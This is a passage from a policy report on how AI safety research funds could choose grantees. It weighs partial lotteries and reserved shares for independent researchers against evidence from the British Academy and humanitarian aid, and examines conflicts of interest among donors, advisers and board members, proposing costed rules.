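Many funders skip the middle step and put every application above the threshold into the draw. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among those that have done this. With this version, a weak proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. Funding the best proposals first prevents the worst of these cases.

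The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly, to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grants go random to beat bias*. This protects quality better than a broader lottery but changes fewer awards. A fund that wants to help unfamiliar applicants needs a lottery pool large enough to include them.

A German funding scheme held its lottery before peer review. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) cites a study linking this order to more women among those selected and a lower estimated cost. Reviewers read fewer proposals, but the lottery can eliminate good ones before anyone reads them.

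A lottery may also reduce the work of applying. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (2018) argues that in an ordinary competition, the work applicants do depends on the value and number of awards, regardless of the proposal's format. In one case it describes, a switch to two-stage applications barely reduced the total workload. In a lottery, applicants have less reason to polish a proposal because they need only reach the threshold, and a place in the draw is worth less when there are fewer awards. The argument was theoretical, and the authors knew of no empirical comparison. They also warned that lotteries might be politically unacceptable, though several funders have since adopted them.

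### Who applied and who won at the British Academy

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social sciences, introduced a lottery for its Small Research Grants in 2022. Its Fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the about 60% that pass enter the draw. The grants are worth up to £10,000, far less than the Alignment Project's £50,000 minimum.

The number of applicants rose by about 70%, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). The latest round had more than 1,100 applications, compared with about 600 before the trial. If the average application took as much work as before, applicants' total work also rose by about 70%. The lottery saves them time overall only if the average application takes at least 41% less work than before.

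More researchers from ethnic minorities applied and won awards. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage rose from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award winners. Black and Black British researchers rose from 3% to 4% of applicants and from 2% to 3% of award winners. It is hard to tell whether the draw itself made selection fairer. These shares imply that Asian applicants' success rate rose only from about 0.83 to 0.87 times that of everyone else, so most of the increase in their share of awards came from their larger share of applications.

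Interim figures suggest a bigger change in selection. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* reports that after four rounds, non-white researchers' share of applications had risen from 25% to 35% and their share of awards from 19% to 34%. These shares imply that their success rate rose from about 0.70 to 0.96 times that of white applicants. The two sets of figures use different categories and probably cover different periods. Neither has a comparison group, so publicity or other changes at the Academy may have contributed.

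The institutional results are more modest. Researchers who were independent or worked outside Oxford, Cambridge and London received 87% of awards, up from 85%. The British Academy says the number of applications from outside those three places did not change. That would mean all the growth in applications came from inside them, so the Academy may have meant the share of applications.

More than 40 independent researchers had received awards by January 2025. That is encouraging, since none of the 56 AI safety awards classified earlier clearly went to someone working alone. But the Academy does not say how many independent researchers applied, or how many of them won before the lottery. It has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to judge the research the grants produced.

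A lottery cannot help anyone who fails the quality check. In the earlier hypothetical round of the Alignment Project, most independents were rejected before the shortlist, so a draw among the 101 shortlisted projects would have changed little. A lower threshold might help more. Suppose that 480 of the 800 applications passed, including 20 of the 40 from independents. If the fund chose 20 outstanding university projects directly and drew lots for the other 40 awards, each of the remaining 460 proposals would have an 8.7% chance of funding. Independents would win 1.7 awards on average, compared with one in the earlier round and three if all applicants had equal chances.

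### The Grand Bargain's 25% target

The best-known attempt to reserve money for smaller, less established recipients was in humanitarian aid. At a summit in Istanbul in May 2016, donors and aid organisations agreed to a set of reforms called the Grand Bargain. They promised that by 2020 at least 25% of humanitarian funding would go to local and national organisations "as directly as possible". Supporters argued that these organisations understood local needs better, and that sending money through UN agencies and international charities, as was usual, meant paying for an extra layer of administration.

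The signatories missed the target by a wide margin. The best figures come from *The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026), which combines the main public database with records from UN agencies and the Red Cross.

| Year | Share received directly from donors | Share including money passed on by others |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.8% | – |
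| 2020 | 2.8% | – |
| 2021 | 1.6% | – |
| 2022 | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| 2023 | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| 2024 | 3.8% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column starts in 2022 because four large UN agencies had not published comparable records before then. The 9.5% in 2024 came to about $3.6bn. From 2022 to 2024, local and national organisations did not reach 25% in any crisis with a UN response plan.

Some money is missing from these figures. A group of international charities said they had passed $717m to local organisations in 2024, but Pearson and Rieger could find only $14m of this in one public database and $24m in another. Even if all $717m were genuine and not already counted, the total would rise to only a little over 11%.

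Even this low share overstates what local charities received, because the target also covers governments in countries that receive aid. Governments got slightly more than a third of the money between 2022 and 2024, and local charities about half. Saudi Arabia was the second-largest provider of "local" funding, mainly because it gave more than $1bn to Yemen's government. The count also includes $300m of Saudi petroleum products for Ukraine's power stations.

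Donors had practical reasons for not giving more directly. *Dispute over 'Grand Bargain' localization commitments boils over* (Edwards, 2017) quotes Jeremy Konyndyk, a former American aid official, as saying that donors lacked the staff to make many grants below $1m. A policy adviser at a British Catholic aid charity said that donors under pressure to cut administration would rather write one large cheque than 100 small ones. AI safety funders could make the same argument about independent researchers.

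The 25% target also applied to all signatories together and not necessarily to each one, according to the *Definitions Paper* (2018) from the IASC, the committee that coordinates humanitarian agencies. A donor that gave nothing directly could say that others should make up the difference. A reserved share in a single fund would be easier to enforce, because one budget holder would have to keep the money available. The Grand Bargain is therefore stronger evidence against voluntary collective targets than against reserved shares.

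### Why country-based pooled funds did better

Country-based pooled funds have a much better record. Donors pay into a fund for one country, an advisory board there helps set priorities, and the UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, manages the grants. In 2016 these funds gave 18% of their money directly to local and national organisations. By 2025 they gave 46%, or 55% including money that other recipients passed on.

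The pooled funds solve part of the donors' staffing problem, because one office in the country can check and manage many small grants. ReliefWeb reports that 17 of 22 donors named pooled funds as their main way of supporting local organisations. An AI safety fund could similarly pay one organisation to handle small grants for several donors.

Between 2022 and 2025 the directly funded share rose from 28% to 46%, but the amount rose only from $336m to $426m because the pooled funds' total budget shrank. Six of the 20 funds active in 2025 gave more than 70% directly to local organisations, while Sudan's fund gave 4%. Pearson and Rieger attribute Sudan's low share partly to the civil war and the long suppression of civil society there.

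In 2025 the ten largest local recipients in each country together received 67% of the direct local funding, and about half of them had also been in their country's top ten the year before. Large charities may find it easier to meet the funds' reporting and financial rules, as established AI safety non-profits would.

In 2026, the United States began to pay $2bn into the pooled funds. By mid-April, the local share of allocations had fallen from 55% to 19%, and the share for UN agencies had risen from 5% to 52%. Pearson and Rieger cite reporters who explain that recipients had to spend the American money within six months and that few local organisations had passed the checks needed to receive it. Pearson and Rieger warn that the percentages will change during the year. The United States has since promised another $1.8bn, according to WAM's *US announces additional $1.8 billion support for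 UN relief programmes* (2026).

OCHA's head wanted 70% of pooled funding to go to local organisations, but this was only an aspiration. A binding reserved share would have to cover new donations too, or one large donor could make it almost meaningless. A fund should also check small recipients before the money arrives. Otherwise, a spending deadline gives officials a good excuse to use the large institutions they already know.

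### What counts as local

The signatories argued for more than a year about what they had promised. A working group that included local charities agreed on definitions in April 2017. According to the director of NEAR, a network of those charities, money counted towards the target only if it came directly from a donor or from a pooled fund that local organisations could apply to. The two bodies leading the work then decided to also count money that had passed through one international organisation. NEAR's members learned of this from an email a week before the signatories' first annual meeting.

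A co-chair of the working group confirmed to Edwards that nobody had consulted the group about the change. She described it as a compromise that would help measure where the money went. NEAR objected that the change rewarded donors for carrying on as before. The final definitions kept the extra intermediary.

IASC's definitions are stricter about subsidiaries. They don't count an organisation as local if it shares finances, contracts or decision-making with an international one. A local organisation can still belong to an international network if it raises its own funds and governs itself.

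The United States Agency for International Development (USAID), which set its own 25% target for 2025, used a looser test. According to Devex's *How USAID will define local in its funding targets*, it planned to count organisations registered and headquartered in the country where they worked, which could include affiliates of international charities. USAID had also used the category of "locally established partner", which required only five years' continuous work in a country and a staff at least half local (Global Nutrition Cluster, 2025).

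Publish What You Fund's *USAID’s measurement approach is undermining its progress on localization* (2024) compared USAID's method with a stricter one in ten countries. For 2023, USAID's method gave a local share of 10.3% and the stricter one gave 5.2%. USAID's share was higher mainly because it left out funding, chiefly for UN projects, and so divided by $2.4bn instead of $4.2bn. The campaign group also criticises USAID for counting affiliates, but this explains little of the difference, since USAID counted $247m as local, only $26m more than the stricter method.

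### Defining a share for independent AI safety researchers

A fund that reserves a share for independent researchers first has to define the total from which the share is taken. Ten per cent of the Alignment Project's £27m would be £2.7m, enough for 22 grants of £120,000. If the fund excluded OpenAI's £5.6m on the grounds that OpenAI has its own rules, the share would fall to £2.14m, but the fund could still advertise 10%. The percentage should apply to money, not the number of awards, because a fund could otherwise meet it with very small grants.

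The fund also has to decide whether computing credits count. Most respondents to a survey about the Grand Bargain's definitions thought that only grants, not goods, should count towards the target. Amazon gives the Alignment Project cloud computing, which is useful but does not cover a researcher's living costs.

The fund should decide who counts as independent by looking at applicants' employment before they apply. The Alignment Project requires its lead applicant to have an employer, so someone who joined a university to receive a grant would no longer count as independent once the grant began. Checking the six months before the application would prevent professors from qualifying by resigning just before the deadline, but it would also exclude people who have just left AI companies, whom AISI especially wants to match with hosts. If the fund wants to support these people, it could use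 its unreserved money.

A share reserved for non-profits needs a limit on the recipient's size as well as a test of its legal status. Resolution is a non-profit with $160m, and one more grant to it could use up the whole share.

A large institution could try to get around these rules by setting up a charity that is separately registered but depends on the institution for money, staff and board members. IASC's affiliation test would catch most such cases. For AI safety, the test would need to be changed so that grants won in open competition don't count as a sign of control, because an independent non-profit may get most of its income from government grants.

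Nominal partners are harder to spot. Suppose a small non-profit leads a £500,000 project and passes £450,000 to a university. The award list would show £500,000 for civil society, although the non-profit kept only a tenth of it. A university could also hire an independent researcher as a consultant for a few days and describe the whole project as joint work. The fund can prevent both by counting only what eligible recipients spend on their own research and by publishing the final figures. A call could include these terms:

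> The fund reserves 10% of its total value, including every donor's contribution and any money donors add later, for independent researchers and small non-profits. An independent researcher is someone who has not worked for a government, AI company or university in the six months before applying, though a host organisation may employ them for the project. A small non-profit is one that spent less than £1m in its last financial year. It does not qualify if a government, AI company or university appoints any of its board, approves its contracts, or supplies more than a quarter of its income other than through open competition. Only cash that eligible recipients spend on their own research counts towards the share, which excludes host fees, computing credits and payments to other institutions. No recipient may receive more than a tenth of the reserved money in one round. Applications must pass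 the same quality threshold as all others, and the fund keeps any unspent money for eligible applicants in the next round. The fund publishes each recipient's name, the amount awarded and the amount passed to others.

### Comparing cost, legality and risk to research quality

The costs below use the earlier rate of £300 for an eight-hour day. They assume 10 minutes to check each of 2,000 donors, 20 minutes to screen each extra application, and two hours to check each of 40 likely winners.

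| | Quadratic funding | Partial lottery | Reserved share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff cost | £12,500, plus audits | £7,000 if applications rise by 70% from 800 | £3,000, plus checks on spending |
| Public money | Hardest to justify | A government department already helps to fund one | Similar to existing limits on who can apply |
| Main risk to quality | Popular projects beat better ones | Good proposals lose by chance | Too few good proposals from eligible applicants |

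Quadratic funding would be the most awkward choice for a public fund because private donors would decide where taxpayers' money went. Buterin and colleagues mention a precedent from another field, New York City's scheme for election campaigns, which pays candidates $6 for every $1 they raise in small donations. A British department would still have to explain why a thousand employees of one company could direct a research budget. It could limit donors' influence by approving the list of projects first and keeping the matching pool small.

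A lottery looks easier to defend. DSIT helps fund the British Academy's scheme, but the Academy runs the draw, so this does not prove that the department could hold one itself. Officials would probably need to state in the call that they regard all proposals in the draw as equally deserving, and then approve the result.

Funds already restrict whole calls to certain types of recipient. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, was open only to researchers at universities and non-profits. It should therefore be possible to restrict a tenth of the money in a similar way. The department would need legal advice on the wording, including how its subsidy rules apply to non-profits that sell services.

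A lottery's risk to quality depends on how well reviewers can rank good proposals. Reviewers in the Canadian health competition agreed poorly with each other, which suggests that they often cannot. If so, drawing lots between proposals with similar scores loses little. A fund would lose more by drawing lots for a few very large grants, where one mistake is expensive, than for many small ones.

A modest reserved share would probably displace only a few projects. In the hypothetical round, independents and non-profits won nine of the 60 awards. If the fund had reserved a fifth of its awards for them, they would have won 12, and the three lowest-scoring university projects would have gone unfunded. Those three might well have been no better than their replacements. The risk of funding weaker projects grows if the share far exceeds the supply of good proposals, so the terms above keep the quality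 threshold and carry over unspent money.

A fund could combine the two rules by drawing lots within the reserved share. If 100 eligible proposals passed the threshold and the money covered 22 grants, each would have a 22% chance. A donor could not then drop a critic's proposal from the final list, but a reviewer who wanted to protect the donor could still reject it at the threshold.

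## Conflicts of interest among funders, advisers and representatives

A reviewer who rejects a proposal in order to protect a donor has a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy defines one as "an actual or perceived conflict between an individual's private interests" and that person's official duties. Because the definition includes perceived conflicts, a fund can have a conflict to manage even if everyone has behaved well. Organisations can also have conflicts, as when an AI company pays for tests of its own models and has a commercial interest in the results.

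### Who runs the AI Safety Fund

The AI developers Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. The initial funding of at least $10m came from these companies, Jaan Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and two American foundations, Packard and Patrick J. McGovern.

The companies had an outside organization run the fund. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) says that Meridian would administer it and an advisory board would help guide its strategy. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes Meridian as an independent administrator. The first grants, in 2024, were for researchers whom the fund had approached, so others could not compete for them.

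The second round had open calls. In the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity, Meridian promised that the fund was independent of its donors and that criticizing them would not rule out a grant. It repeated the promise a month later in the fund's *RFP* (2024) on AI agents. Applicants also had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy.

Proposals for these two calls were due in January 2025. That June, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), the Forum awarded the second round in November. People who had applied when the fund had a separate administrator therefore got their answer from the donors' association.

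The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit under a section of American tax law meant for business associations rather than charities. Representatives of its member companies oversee it, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. The six board members listed in its annual report work for Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and four of them have jobs in policy or public affairs.

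The Forum now awards the grants, but it has not named the people who score the applications. It described the second round only as "a rigorous review process". Meridian's reviewers may have finished scoring before the handover, in which case the Forum may have done little more than approve their choices. Alternatively, the Forum's staff may have made the selection themselves. Neither the annual report nor the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page mentions an advisory board.

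None of this shows that a company chose or vetoed a grant. The fund has supported work that could embarrass its donors, including SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well AI models can help with practical problems in virus research. But Meridian's independence no longer protects applicants. The Forum calls the fund a $12m initiative and has reported about $9.2m in awards, so less than $3m can be left. A company would want early sight of any plan to find weaknesses in its model, so applicants should first ask who will read their proposals, whether company staff are among the readers, and whether the promise about critics still holds.

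### Influence through the choice of topics

Donors can shape research without interfering in how proposals are scored. The ARM Fund argues in *The case for independent AI safety funding* that AI companies prefer safety work that suits their strengths and finances, and neglect subjects such as alignment theory and interpretability research on small models. Its example is the AI Safety Fund's emphasis on tests for dangerous capabilities. The ARM Fund has its own interest here, because it is asking for donations to a rival fund.

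The AI Safety Fund's rules partly support the criticism. Its first round paid only for research on deployed versions of the most advanced general-purpose models, and its call on AI agents had a similar restriction. A mathematician working on alignment theory could not have qualified. Yet a sceptical public would also want outside tests of deployed models, and companies have reasons to avoid them. The Alignment Project, which also takes company money, funds a good deal of theory. The bias in topics may therefore come more from how a particular fund writes its calls than from company money itself.

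### OpenAI's assurance and the donors' scores

OpenAI gave £5.6m to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total. In February 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported the company's assurance that the money would not influence selection. But the rules that the AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2025 allow each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria.

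The two are compatible because the rule permits donors to score but does not require them to. Applicants had to submit full proposals by 15 October 2025, four months before the announcement of OpenAI's gift, and OpenAI says its money pays for more of the projects that had already passed expert review. If AISI simply funded the next projects on the panel's list, OpenAI had no say in who won.

OpenAI denied influencing "the existing process", but that process already let every funder apply its own criteria. The denial could therefore be literally true even if OpenAI scored the approved projects, though the more natural reading is that it left the choice to AISI. The denial also covers only OpenAI. Anthropic and Amazon backed the project from the start, when the scoring took place, and AISI has not published whether they or any other donor used their right to score.

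Suppose the panel approved and ranked 70 projects, the earlier money paid for the top 48, and a new donor could afford 12 more. If the donor must fund numbers 49 to 60, a critic of the company who ranked 50th gets a grant. If the donor may choose any 12 of the remaining 22, it can pass over the critic. Every winner would have been vetted in either case, so the award list would look equally respectable.

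AISI's records could answer the question. Researchers could use a freedom of information request to ask which donor paid for each award, whether any donor scored it, and whether any donor declined to pay for a project the panel had recommended. The department might withhold some of this as commercially confidential, but the number of donor refusals should be easier to release than the reasons for them.

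The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a possible conflict of interest because its priority access to leading models depends on the companies that make them. This gives it some incentive to avoid offending those companies, and keeping company money out of a fund would not remove that incentive.

### Who can delay publication

Restrictions on publishing results from the Alignment Project vary with the donor and the project, so the AI Security Institute told applicants to clarify any requirements with the funder before releasing findings. Projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information.

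Deciding case by case whether to restrict publication makes sense, since one project may prove a theorem and another may find a way to break a model's safeguards. But the terms should be in the agreement before anyone signs it, because a team that learns of a restriction after a year's work has little power to bargain. A late restriction does more harm to independent researchers, who may have only publications to show the next funder.

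The AI Safety Fund set a more open default in its 2024 calls, asking applicants to plan for open release and justify any limits on access. Publication can still be delayed. Nemesys Insights, a company that received money from the fund, developed about 1,000 prompts to test whether AI models help with bacterial weapons. In late 2025 the Frontier Model Forum wrote that the data and papers would be published after an "information hazard review", a check on whether publication would help attackers.

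The review is a sensible precaution, but the Forum did not identify who carries it out. A finding that a donor's model gives useful advice on weapons may be both dangerous to publish and embarrassing to the donor, and an outsider could not tell which concern had delayed it. Someone with no tie to the donor should therefore make the decision within a fixed time.

### Sponsorship and results in medicine

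The best evidence on whether sponsors affect findings comes from medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) compiled 75 papers comparing company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report results in favour of the product and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favourable results, roughly 64% of the company-funded ones would.

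The usual checks on study quality did not explain the difference. Company-funded studies did about as well on most of them and better on blinding (keeping patients or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment), but their conclusions agreed less well with their results. Even when its trials are sound, a sponsor can favour its drug by testing it against a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Part of the difference could arise without bias, since companies may fund trials only when they already expect success.

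AI safety research differs from drug trials in its funding and subject matter. A drug company often designs the trial of its own product and employs the people who analyse it. In the Alignment Project, companies contribute to a pool that a government body manages, and much of the work is theoretical, with no product to favour. Company-funded tests of a company's own model are much closer to the medical case, but the 27% figure should not be applied even to them, because nobody has a comparable set of AI studies. The medical evidence is still a reason to examine a test's design and unpublished results as well as the published analysis.

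### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which funds research on air pollution, has dealt with opposing interests among its funders since 1980. Its two main sponsors are the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which sets limits on vehicle emissions, and the motor industry, which has to meet them. Neither could expect the other to trust research that it had paid for alone, so each has traditionally supplied about half of HEI's core budget.

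An independent board governs the Health Effects Institute (HEI). A Research Committee of scientists chooses the studies and oversees them. When a study ends, a separate Review Committee, which had no part in choosing it, assesses the final report and writes a commentary. This separation matters because people who chose a study have a reason to defend it. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the result suits a sponsor.

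The design had its hardest test in the 1990s. Two large studies, by researchers at Harvard and the American Cancer Society, had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths, and the EPA relied on them for new limits in 1997. Industry critics demanded the data, but the researchers had promised participants confidentiality. HEI, which got half its core money from an industry that would have preferred a different result, appointed an outside team under the statistician Daniel Krewski and arranged its access to the data. In 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. It put the death rate in the most polluted of Harvard's six cities 28% above that in the cleanest, compared with 26% in the original study.

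HEI has also published corrections in the other direction. In 2002 researchers found that a setting in common statistical software had exaggerated the effect of pollution in an HEI-funded study of 90 American cities. HEI had the work redone and reviewed, and the following year it published the results, which lowered the main estimate by about a third.

This has never satisfied critics. In 2013 Lamar Smith, chair of the US House science committee, subpoenaed the EPA for the data behind the two pollution studies. He and his allies objected that the public still could not check the studies, despite Krewski's reanalysis. People who distrust the industry can object that its money gives it a voice in HEI's research plans, and that a company facing regulation always gains from another few years of study. Balancing a regulator against an industry also gives no vote to people who live beside busy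 roads.

Equal funding stops either sponsor from dominating, but the budget would halve if either withdrew. A fund that copied HEI would need donors to commit money for several years, so that they could not punish an unwelcome finding at the next renewal.

The second committee is the easiest part to copy for AI safety. If two reviewers each spent a day on the final report of each of the Alignment Project's 60 projects, the work would take 120 days. At the earlier rate of £300 a day, it would cost £36,000, or about 0.13% of the fund. Equal funding would be harder, because governments would have to match every pound from companies and AISI has not published what each backer gave.

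### LawZero and the Alignment Project's advisers

LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, received an Alignment Project grant to develop what it calls Scientist AI, a system meant to be safe by design. Bengio is also one of the Alignment Project's expert advisers. The UK AI Security Institute named him as LawZero's founder when it announced the grant, but its page of advisers lists only his university and the research institute Mila, so readers need both pages to learn that an adviser founded a grant recipient.

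The advisers guide the fund but, as far as AISI's publications show, have no vote on grants. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reported that the advisory board leads the project, but AISI is the better authority on its own fund.

The published rules on conflicts of interest give little detail. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it would consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, but did not define a conflict or explain what would happen if it found one. Its application guidance has no rule for advisers. Stricter internal rules may well exist, because civil servants have general duties to manage conflicts.

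Nothing in these documents suggests that Bengio took part in the decision, or that LawZero's proposal did not deserve its grant. If a fund barred every adviser's organisation from applying, people like Bengio, who is among the most cited computer scientists in the world, would have to choose between advising and applying, and the fund would lose either good advice or good proposals. AISI could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the award announcement stating whether the adviser saw the application or discussed it with anyone who scored it.

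Recusal (standing aside from a decision) does not address every way an adviser can influence funding. An adviser who helps choose the research priorities may, in good faith, recommend the subjects they work on, and their own proposals will then fit the call. Standing aside when the panel later meets cannot undo that advantage. A fund can reduce the problem by publishing who suggested each priority and by taking suggestions from people who do not intend to apply.

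### Civil-society members who need the money

The same test applies to the civil-society seats proposed earlier. A board member who works alone on alignment may depend on grants for income, and so may have a stronger personal interest in an award than a professor whose salary continues without one. A charity's representative has a conflict whenever the charity applies for funding.

Members should be treated as having a conflict of interest when a decision affects their own grant, employer or close colleagues, but not because of their general views. An independent researcher who votes to relax an employment rule helps independent researchers as a class, perhaps including themselves, and a professor who votes to keep it helps universities. The seats exist so that members can voice such interests, and a rule that treated doing so as a conflict would disqualify everyone.

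A board member who applies to a call should take no part in any decision on it from the day it opens. Recusal from only their own application is too weak, because when 101 proposals compete for 60 grants, voting down any rival improves the member's own chances. An alternate should take the member's seat, since leaving it empty would make awards harder to win. Under the earlier terms, the nine-member board needs five votes to make an award regardless of how many members are present, so with two absent, a project would need five votes out of seven.

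This rule costs independents more than professors. At the Alignment Project's 7.5% success rate, the chance to apply for £120,000 is worth £9,000 on average, while the seven days' paid reviewing estimated earlier comes to £2,100. A researcher who gave up applying for two years to serve would in effect be making a large donation to the fund. Members should be free to choose before each call whether to vote or apply, which would keep the rule strict without reserving the seats for people who don't need grants.

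### Rules a fund could adopt

These rules add to the selection board terms of reference set out earlier, which require only that members follow the fund's conflict rules.

A fund can limit conflicts of interest by adopting the following rules. Donors do not score applications or choose among approved projects. If a donor may refuse to pay for an approved project, the fund publishes the number of refusals and each donor's reasons. It also publishes each donor's contribution and which awards it paid for. Everyone who advises, scores, votes or manages grants publishes their employers, paid work, directorships, relevant shareholdings and grants from the past three years, and tells a conflicts officer in confidence about family and close personal relationships. Nobody reads, discusses, scores or votes on an application from an employer, an organisation they founded or help to run, a relative or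 close friend, or anyone they have published with in the past three years. The minutes record each recusal. Anyone who applies to a call, or whose organisation does, takes no part in decisions on that call after it opens, and an alternate takes their place. Advisers, reviewers and board members serve for at most four years and then wait two years before serving again. The fund publishes a short reason for each award and privately sends each unsuccessful applicant their scores and a reason. Recipients may publish without approval, but the fund may delay publication by up to 60 days to check for security risks or personal data. A person with no tie to any donor makes that check and gives written reasons for any longer restriction. An applicant may appeal within 20 working days on the grounds of an undeclared conflict, a broken rule or a factual error, but not because they disagree with a scientific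 judgement. A person from outside the field decides the appeal. If it succeeds, new reviewers assess the application, and the fund keeps back enough money to pay for one average grant.

The estimates below use the Alignment Project's 800 applications and 101 shortlisted proposals, and cost an eight-hour day at £300. They assume an hour a year for each of 30 people to declare interests, an hour for a substitute to read each shortlisted proposal after a recusal, and two days to train each new board member. They also assume that each reason takes ten minutes to write, that one in 20 unsuccessful applicants appeals, and that each appeal takes two hours.

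| Rule | Yearly cost | Main difficulty in a small field |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | £1,100 | Many of the relevant ties are friendships |
| Recusal | £2,300 | The people who know the work best have to leave |
| Term limits | £1,400 | Replacements run out |
| Reasons | £5,000 | Applicants may recognise the reviewer |
| Appeals | £2,800, plus about £450,000 held back | Outsiders are rare |

The running costs come to about £12,600, less than 0.05% of the fund. If no appeal succeeds, the money held back for appeals can pay for another grant. Finding enough people is harder than meeting these costs.

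Suppose the field has 300 active researchers, each with ties to 20 of the others, and nine of them sit on a board. If the ties were random, about 46% of applications would come from someone with a tie to at least one board member. In a field of 3,000, the figure would be about 6%. Even in the smaller field, the board could still function, because on average fewer than one member would have to step out for each application. But the member who steps out will often be the only one who has read the applicant's earlier work. The fund could exclude that member from the discussion and the vote but let them answer factual questions in writing, on the record.

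Shorter term limits require more members. Over ten years, a nine-seat board needs about 23 members if each serves four years, and 45 if each serves two. If 40 suitable people were willing to serve, a two-year limit would leave the board without enough candidates, which is why the rules allow a second term. Members should leave in different years so that the board does not lose all its experience at once.

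A retired judge or an official from a health charity could decide appeals without knowing any computer science, because the task is to judge whether someone declared a conflict or followed a rule.
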